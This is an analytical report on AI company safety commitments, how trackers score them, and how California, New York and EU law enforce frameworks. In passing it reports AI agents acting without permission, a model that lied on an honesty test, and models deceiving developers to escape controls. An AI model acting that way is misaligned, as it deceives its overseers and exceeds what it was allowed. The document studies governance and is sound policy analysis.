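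An agreement among leading companies also controls less than INPO did, because running a reactor requires a licence, while anyone can download an open-weight model. Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries no longer seem to believe they can keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. Restraint by a few companies can give defenders time to prepare, but this benefit shrinks as others catch up.

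When AI changes quickly, companies have an advantage over legislators because they can replace an outdated test within weeks. But the rapid change also makes companies' promises harder to check. King and Lenox could follow the same chemicals for ten years, whereas a hacking test from 2024 may be too easy to distinguish between the models of 2026. A company that can quickly rewrite a threshold can also do so because the old one has become inconvenient. On balance, this weakens self-regulation unless someone outside the company continues the old measurements or approves the new ones.

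The rarity and severity of the worst outcomes weaken it most. If the chance of a catastrophe were 20% a year, three years would still pass without one about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), so a clean record is weak evidence of safety. Researchers studying 304 chemical accidents still got imprecise results. Fear of a shared disaster can unite an industry, as it united the nuclear utilities, but the threat of paying for the damage is limited by what a company is worth. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $5 trillion of harm can pay for at most a fifth of it. Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that legal liability is necessary but not enough.

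Near misses are the best available substitute for a record of disasters. INPO shares warnings about them with utilities but not with the public. For AI, a useful record would need common definitions, reports from every leading developer, and enough published detail for outsiders to tell whether a rise in reported near misses is due to worse models or better monitoring.

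## Do trackers of AI commitments measure conduct or publication?

Outsiders can rarely test an unreleased model, but they can read a company's promises and look for evidence that it kept them. Several groups do this and publish scores or ratings.

Most of them start from two sets of promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have staff and outside experts probe major new models for dangers, to limit access to unreleased model weights "to those whose job function requires it", to reward people who report weaknesses, and to publish what each model can and cannot do. Nobody set up a way to check, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments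 to the White House?*

The second set is in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies agreed to it that May, and four more joined later. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, they pledged to test their models for dangers, secure the weights and publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A forum post from the time, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, welcomed the pledges but observed that people paid almost no attention to whether companies followed such documents.

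### How the trackers score companies

Wang and colleagues split the White House commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Two of the team independently scored 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors. A company earned a point only if its own published material, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had kept that part of the promise. OpenAI scored highest with 25 points out of 30 (83%), Apple scored lowest with 4 (13%), and the average was 53%. On the security of model weights, 11 of the 16 companies earned no points.

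The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a wider scope. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, gathers evidence on 37 indicators from public material and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts each decide how to weight the indicators and give the companies letter grades in six areas, and the institute averages the grades. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

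Researchers at SaferAI, another non-profit, grade only the text of frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and G42, an Emirati company, at 24%. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

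METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the policies of the same 12 companies to show which of nine elements each contains, but gives no scores. All 12 contain some provision for accountability, for example. On the finer scale that Stelling and colleagues used, however, seven of the 12 companies got 0% for involving internal auditors.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, launched its Seoul Commitment Tracker nine days after the deadline for publishing frameworks. The group found that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the commitment. It also runs a dashboard called Watchtower, which records changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them.

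| Tracker | Subject | Scale | Main evidence | How recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | White House commitments | 30 yes/no points | Companies' own publications | End of 2024 |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices generally | A+ to F | Public material, tests and a survey | June 2026 |
| Stelling and colleagues | Text of frameworks | 0–100% | The frameworks alone | 2025 |
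| METR | Text of frameworks | Present or absent | The frameworks alone | December 2025 |
| The Midas Project | Seoul commitments | A rating for each company | Published policies | Launched February 2025 |

SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. But AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, two well-known trackers by Zach Stein-Perlman, have not been updated since September 2025. The published scores from Stelling and colleagues also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework.

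The rankings depend heavily on what the scorers read. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind (21% against 20%), while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues say this is because Meta's framework contains firmer promises about modelling risks and monitoring released models, while other trackers also count research and reports on individual models.

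### Sorting one tracker's indicators

Some process indicators require only a document or a signature. This selection from the Future of Life Institute's index separates these "publication" indicators from those that cover other work.

| Indicator | What it covers | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| System Prompt Transparency | Whether the company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models | Publication |
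| Survey Engagement | Whether the company answered the institute's own survey | Publication |
| Whistleblowing Policy Transparency | How much of the policy outsiders can read | Publication |
| Pre-deployment External Safety Testing | Whether independent experts tested the model before release | Process |
| Human Uplift Trials | Whether the company ran experiments on how much a model helps people do harm | Process |
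| Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark | How the model behaves in standard tests | Outcome |
| Major Safety Incidents & Response | Harm linked to the company's products, and what the company did about it | Outcome and process |

A rough sort of all 37 indicators puts 17 mainly under publication, 15 under other processes and 5 under outcomes. Several could reasonably be classified differently, but publication is clearly a large part of the index. The outcome indicators also have limits. One reviewer thought passing the standard tests showed only "basic functionality", and the institute advises readers to treat those results as a minimum.

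The three indicators on whistleblowing cover whether outsiders can read a company's policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Meta's policy scored 4.7 out of 10 for quality, not far behind Anthropic's 5.7, the best of the nine. But reviewers marked Meta down because it had enforced an agreement not to criticise the company and had suppressed dissent in other cases, which a tracker based only on policies would have missed.

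No company earned a point for measuring whether its whistleblowing system works, for instance by counting cases of retaliation. This score, too, depends on what companies publish, because the institute gives a zero whenever it finds no information. A company that keeps such figures private gets the same score as one that has never collected them.

### How to raise a score by publishing

Under Wang and colleagues' method, a company can gain points by publicly describing its existing practices, without improving them. Suppose it already keeps its model weights in a secure environment, restricts access to them and monitors for theft by insiders, but says nothing about this in public. It gets none of the three points for weight security. If it then describes these practices on its website, its total rises by 3 ÷ 30, or ten percentage points.

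Some points were even easier to earn. All 16 companies got one for joining a forum on safety standards, because they all belonged to the same government-run consortium. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the promise to protect children was too vague for a stricter test.

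They defend their reliance on companies' own publications on three grounds: the promises were public and prominent, the companies say they favour transparency, and each company controls its own score by deciding what to disclose. They accept that secrecy about security can be legitimate. But each weight-security indicator had been met by at least one company, so they think the others could reveal more without putting their weights at risk. The objection to relying on publications does not apply to the seven indicators on public reporting, because the companies had promised to publish.

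Publication can also change a company's place in the Future of Life Institute's ranking, which averages grades from six equally weighted areas. Mistral came ninth and last, with an overall score of 0.33. If it raised its information-sharing grade from D− (0.7 points) to B (3.0 points) and its other grades stayed the same, its overall score would rise by 2.3 ÷ 6, or about 0.38, to 0.71. That would move it up to seventh place, ahead of xAI.

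The institute concedes that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, that it cannot verify individual claims, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It uses the survey to fill some of the gaps, but companies write the survey answers too.

A framework's score can also rise when only its wording changes. Stelling and colleagues give less credit for "may" than for "will", so a company that changed "we may consider pausing" to "we will pause" could raise its score as soon as it published the new text, even if it never paused. The rule is reasonable because nobody can hold a company to "may". Stelling and colleagues also admit that a company could score well for setting thresholds or hiring auditors even if the thresholds were far too high or the auditors lacked expertise or independence.

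Stelling and colleagues score frameworks on what companies write in them, even if the companies do more in practice, because a framework is meant to be public. A low score means that the document, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. Detailed promises may expose a company to legal claims, but the researchers regard that exposure as part of the accountability a framework should provide. They have published the reasoning and quotations behind all 780 scores, so readers who disagree can assign their own.

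This is a fair defence of grading documents, but the grades still do not measure safety, and readers of a league table can easily assume that they do.

### Have poor scores changed conduct?

The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". There are signs that companies now disclose more. In July 2025 the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) listed OpenAI as the only company to have published its whistleblowing policy. By the 2026 edition Anthropic had published one too. When the December 2025 edition came out, Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, welcomed the first participation of five leading companies in the institute's survey. Five companies also answered in 2026, but xAI, which had taken part before, did not.

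Meta provides the best evidence of a change in conduct. It rose from sixth place to fourth between those two editions, and reviewers noted that it had run more internal and external tests as well as publishing a fuller framework. But the institute also observes that companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Meta had received poor grades before without making such a change, so the timing does not suggest that the index caused it.

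Other changes were for the worse. In mid-2025 the institute praised Anthropic for running the only trials in which people attempted biology tasks with a model's help. In 2026 it reported that no company had run such trials on the flagship models the institute assessed, although Anthropic describes some for Claude Mythos Preview. The four highest-ranked companies had also all weakened their promises to pause, but Anthropic still came first with the same C+ grade.

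A tracker can at least make a broken or weakened promise newsworthy. Journalists almost never noticed when companies missed their climate targets, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the companies' retreat from their pledges on pausing when the institute published its grades. Wang and colleagues cite a similar benefit from an index that ranks technology companies on users' rights. Kogen (2024) drew on internal documents and interviews with companies and campaigners, and found that the index gave social movements information they could use.

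None of this shows that a poor score led an AI company to adopt a safeguard. There is better evidence that monitoring alcohol advertising had an effect, because researchers named particular programmes and then measured who saw advertisements during them. An AI company that receives a D for "risk assessment" has no such list of faults to correct, and outsiders have no independent figures to check whether it did. The detailed suggestions that Stelling and colleagues make for each company come closer to such a list, but they concern the text of the framework.

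### Evidence about what companies did

Better evidence comes from comparing an event, such as a model release, with the rule that applied that day. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives several examples from the Midas Project's Watchtower.

The simplest case concerns xAI, which published its full framework in August 2025, six months late. Under the framework, the company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. It later released another model that scored 49%. One result just inside a limit does not prove gaming, but managers of English ambulance services produced many such results when their jobs depended on meeting a target.

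Google's case is harder to judge. Google promised in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then that Google had run additional ones. If so, Google may have kept its promise to evaluate the model without publishing proof. The case would count as a failure in a tracker of publications but as "unverified" in a tracker of conduct.

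In the same month OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on its own aims. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Two outside commentators thought the wording was clear. No independent body could settle the disagreement before the release.

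These cases are better evidence of conduct than any score for a framework. But the Midas Project is looking for violations, and a list of violations does not show how often companies kept their promises. Three disputed releases out of five would be a much worse record than three out of a hundred.

Incident reports are another kind of evidence. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed cases in which its AI agents had misbehaved, and it was slow to tell Australia's government about one of them. A useful report would include what the agent did, when the company noticed, and when it told the people affected. The delay is particularly informative because a company cannot shorten it by writing a better policy.

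Trackers may give worse scores to the companies that disclose most. Suppose company A publishes 20 incidents and outsiders discover one more, while company B publishes 2 and outsiders discover 8 more. A simple count makes A look worse, with 21 incidents to B's 10, even though A disclosed 95% of its known incidents itself and B only 20%. A tracker could publish both the count and the share each company disclosed itself, along with how long each took to notify those affected.

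Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute already make some allowance for candour. When Alibaba Cloud reported that an AI agent had acted without permission, they credited the company with having "properly addressed it" and praised its openness about its models' tendency to misbehave. They criticised no one merely because of the report. Reviewers disagreed about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. Some noted this in the companies' favour, while others considered it too little to evaluate.

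### A record of one promise

A short record can separate publication from conduct, as this one does for Anthropic's promise to the White House about insider theft. It uses evidence that Wang and colleagues collected.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Wording | "establishing a robust insider threat detection program", consistent with the protection of the company's most valuable trade secrets |
| Date | July 2023 |
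| What would count as keeping it | An outside auditor confirms that the programme covers everyone who can reach the weights, and staged attempts at theft set off an alarm |
| Evidence | Anthropic's security standard includes an insider-risk programme |
| Source | Anthropic's own publication, from before the end of 2024 |
| Result | Published: yes. In operation: unverified. Effective: unknown |
| Later changes | September 2023: the White House changed which models the commitments covered for new signatories. May 2025: Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its standard had to withstand |

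Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic the point, which was correct under their rules. The company would probably still earn it after May 2025, even though the standard then required less of the programme, because the yes/no score records only whether the programme exists.

The September 2023 change could decide whether a promise applies to a particular model. The original text covered models more powerful than any then on the market. For the companies that joined later, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. If a developer catching up with its rivals released a model much stronger than its previous best, the second definition would cover it, but the first might not.

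### Counting promises that companies withdraw

How a tracker treats withdrawn promises can change a company's score more than the evidence does. Suppose a company made ten promises. Four were to publish something, such as a framework or a report on each new model, and it kept them all. Of the six about its conduct, it kept two, broke one, and withdrew three before anyone could test them. The withdrawn promises were to pause if safeguards were not ready, to let outsiders test models before release, and to guard against theft by its own staff.

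| Promises | Kept | Broken | Withdrawn | Score without withdrawn promises | Score with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To publish | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| About conduct | 2 | 1 | 3 | 67% | 33% |
| All | 6 | 1 | 3 | 86% | 60% |

The company can truthfully say it has kept 86% of its current commitments, although it has kept only a third of its original promises about conduct. The same choice produced the gap between the success rates for corporate climate targets.

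A tracker's scores can also leave out companies that never published the document it grades. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that had promised a framework but not produced one, and exclude them from the scores. Counting those six as zeros would lower the median from 18% to 13.5%. Excluding them makes sense in a study of what frameworks contain, but the lower figure is a better guide to how well companies kept their promise to write one.

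Counting every withdrawn promise as broken would be too harsh. A company may replace a poor rule with a stricter one, and a tracker that penalises all changes would encourage companies to keep bad rules or promise less. Trackers can also miss changes made between a draft and the final text. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks when it came out in July 2025, and that the final framework in August omitted them. xAI had not formally adopted those thresholds, so it would be wrong to call them broken promises, but a tracker that began with the August text would have no record of them.

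## Does the law change how AI companies keep to their frameworks?

Until recently, a company that broke its own framework risked little more than bad publicity. Since 1 January 2026, doing so may also break the law in California. New York's law takes effect a year later, and the European Union's rules have applied since August 2025. If codes work best with strong backing, these laws should make companies keep to their frameworks more closely.

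A law can impose three different duties on a developer:

- **To have a framework.** The company must write one and usually publish it.
- **To follow it.** The company must do what its own text says.
- **To reach a set level of safety.** Someone outside the company decides how safe a model must be, whatever the company has promised.

California and New York impose the first two. The EU goes some way towards the third.

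### What the laws require

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | More than 10²⁶ | Presumed above 10²⁵; regulators can add others |
| Companies with the main duties | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Any company offering such a model in the EU |
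| Framework | Published | Published | Sent to the EU's AI Office; a summary published where necessary |
| Must the company follow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signs the code |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
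| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a company's framework to explain how the company deals with catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover capability thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights, among other subjects. The company also has to publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

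The law leaves the content of these safeguards to the company. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explains in an analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks. Legislators had also weakened the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Among other changes, they dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million, according to another analysis by the committee (2025).

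New York's RAISE Act took a similar path. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required a level of safety by banning the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. The amendments removed the ban and, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, replaced much of the act's text with California's. Large developers must still "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, as the law firm Davis Polk puts it.

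New York kept one advantage over California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's financial regulator has broad power to make rules under the act, so it may be able to demand more detail without a new law. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

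The EU's AI Act is a binding law that requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of control over the model. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to satisfy regulators in another way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

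A company that signs that chapter must define measurable levels of risk, decide in advance which levels are acceptable, and proceed with a model only if its risks are within the acceptable levels. The company proposes the levels itself, so this is not quite a government standard. But the European Commission can run its own evaluation of a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. California's attorney general has no comparable power under SB 53.

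The fines differ even more. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the largest European fine, 3% of revenue, would be $600 million. California's largest fine is $1 million per violation, which the company takes in about every 26 minutes. California could fine it for several violations, but would need 600 maximum fines to match the European one. A $1 million fine is unlikely to delay a release worth hundreds of millions of dollars, though the publicity of a lawsuit might.

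### Does a duty to follow the text make the text vaguer?

Suppose company A writes in its framework that outside experts will spend 200 hours trying to defeat its safeguards before each release. Company B writes that it will do "appropriate testing". A rival is about to release a similar model, so both stop testing early, A after 150 hours and B after 20. A has broken its framework and may have broken the law, while B probably hasn't done either, even though it tested far less.

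A duty to follow one's own text therefore gives companies a reason to promise little. SB 53 limits this in three ways. A framework must cover every subject on the law's list. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. But a company can follow all these rules and still replace a firm promise with a weak one.

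SB 53 punishes a company for breaking a promise in its framework, but doesn't stop the company from removing the promise first. Anthropic did something close to this in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect.

There is little sign that the law caused that change. Anthropic gave other reasons for it, and OpenAI had added its exception for careless competitors before SB 53 passed. The timing is more suggestive for xAI, which dropped its draft capability thresholds in August 2025, the month the EU's duties began and a month before California's governor signed SB 53. However, one of xAI's models had just exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks, which would have been reason enough to drop the thresholds.

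Some evidence suggests the opposite, since Meta published a fuller framework as the legal deadlines approached. The laws may well have made frameworks longer and more complete while making companies more careful about firm promises. To find out, researchers could count the promises that contain a number, a deadline or the word "will" in each company's last framework before a law and its first one after it. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

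A company can also keep its more ambitious promises separate from the framework it publishes to comply with the law. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and said that its separate Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. There is a good reason to do this, because a company may be willing to promise more if a small lapse will not end in court. But a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may fall outside the legal duty to comply, so anyone tracking these companies now has to check which document a promise is in.

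### Enforcement so far

The law's first public test came within weeks, when the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's disputed release of GPT-5.3-Codex had also violated SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected the complaint and said it had clarified its framework's ambiguous wording in the safety report published with the model.

Before SB 53, a dispute over an AI company's framework was an argument about whether the company had kept its word. Now a court could decide it, but SB 53 does not specify who should benefit when a framework is unclear. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, since that party could have written it more clearly. Vague wording would become a risk for companies if judges treated frameworks the same way, but it would protect them if judges accepted a company's own later explanation.

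By early December there was no sign of a public response from California's attorney general, who alone can seek penalties under the law, though an investigation might be under way in private. So far, the complaint shows that SB 53 gives watchdogs a new argument to use against companies, but it doesn't show that companies face much risk of penalties.

A more serious case showed how narrow the law is. In August, state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI about a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They accused the company of "unprecedented and alarming misconduct" and warned that it may have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy laws. SB 53 did not cover the incident, according to Pho (2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake.

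The law's definition of a reportable incident helps explain the gap. Developers must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A model can break into another company's computers without triggering either reporting requirement. Older, more general laws may therefore do more to punish such a break-in than the law written for frontier AI.

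The public will learn little even from the incidents that companies do report. The California Legislature exempted the reports from the state's public records law, along with companies' summaries of the risks from internal use. The state will publish yearly summaries that don't name companies. The public likewise learns little from the nuclear industry's confidential warnings.

The European record is too short to judge, since the Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026. Compulsory carbon disclosure in Britain gives some reason for optimism, because emissions fell even at companies that already published them. But British companies all had to report the same quantity, whereas each AI company writes its own framework, so a duty to follow it means something different at each company.

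The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) offers a more patient defence of SB 53. It argues that legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules, and that the law should first produce evidence to support later ones. On this view, the lack of fines in the first year matters less than whether officials learn enough from the companies' reports to write better standards. The paper acknowledges that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity and make sure it hears about serious incidents.

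### Counting operations

These duties apply only to the models the law covers. The main test for coverage is the amount of computing used in training, which is easier to measure than how dangerous a model is. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, argues that such a threshold is the best available way to draw a clear and verifiable line, provided governments can update it quickly.

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Such models are not frontier models under SB 53, which shows why updating the law's definition matters.

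Whether a law covers a model depends partly on which computing the law counts. California adds the computing used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for the original run and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10²⁵, just below California's threshold. If the developer later upgrades the model with another 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. New York's final text uses the same threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so the model would be well above it from the start. The Commission's guidelines also count computing used to produce artificial training data, which can raise the total further.

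According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so leaving out the later stages of training cannot explain it. A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" is still consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations. He guessed that the Mythos and Fable models did.

If he is right, SB 53 still covers Anthropic, because a company that has trained even one frontier model counts as a frontier developer. But the duties apply to its frontier models, so for a Claude model below the frontier threshold, the law does not require Anthropic to publish a report at release or apply its framework. The public may not notice a difference, because Anthropic publishes long reports on its new models anyway, but for the smaller models those reports remain voluntary.

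The gap will grow as training methods improve. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, and a model needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025. An equally capable model would need about 7 × 10²⁵ in 2026, which is outside California's law, and about 7 × 10²⁴ by 2028, which is also below the EU's threshold. It would be just as dangerous as the 2025 model, and many more companies could afford to train it.

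The EU can change which models its law covers more easily than California can. The Commission can designate a model below the training threshold as a systemic risk, and can change the threshold without a new act of parliament. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the legislature can adopt them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust who was covered. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the California law for being hard to update.

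The amount of computing used to train a model is also harder to verify than it looks. One of the California Legislature's criteria for the state's yearly review is whether people outside the company can tell if a model is covered. The inflated public estimates of Claude's training computing suggest that they often can't, and might have led an outsider to assume that the law covered a model when it did not. There is no evidence that Anthropic kept any model below the law's threshold to avoid it, and Anthropic gains far more from saving computing than from avoiding a report. But a company could avoid the law this way with little chance that anyone outside would notice.

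### What a stronger law would add

California's government now wants to go further. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out recommendations under which the state, rather than the companies, would set minimum safety standards. Independent testers would check models during training as well as before release, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. These are still proposals, but the governor has signed two narrower laws. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

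*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would also require AI companies to do more than follow their own frameworks. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. In July, by contrast, the original FRONTIER Act aimed to replace the states' different rules with uniform national ones.

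| Proposal | Safety standards | Who tests the models | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | None that bind companies | Independent organisations | Government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Tied to a licence | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Set by the government | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government can block a dangerous model |

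Of the three drafts, the SAFE AI Act differs most from current law, and it is the only one with a Republican backer. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others, and it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Evaluators inside a company could also see models before the company uses them internally, whereas SB 53 leaves that assessment to the company. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

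The federal government is still relying on voluntary promises. On 3 December 2026, the White House's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines under a "nonbinding" accord (the news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). They can meet the first deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor. Since the companies will do the hiring, the auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as the factory auditors in Gujarat.
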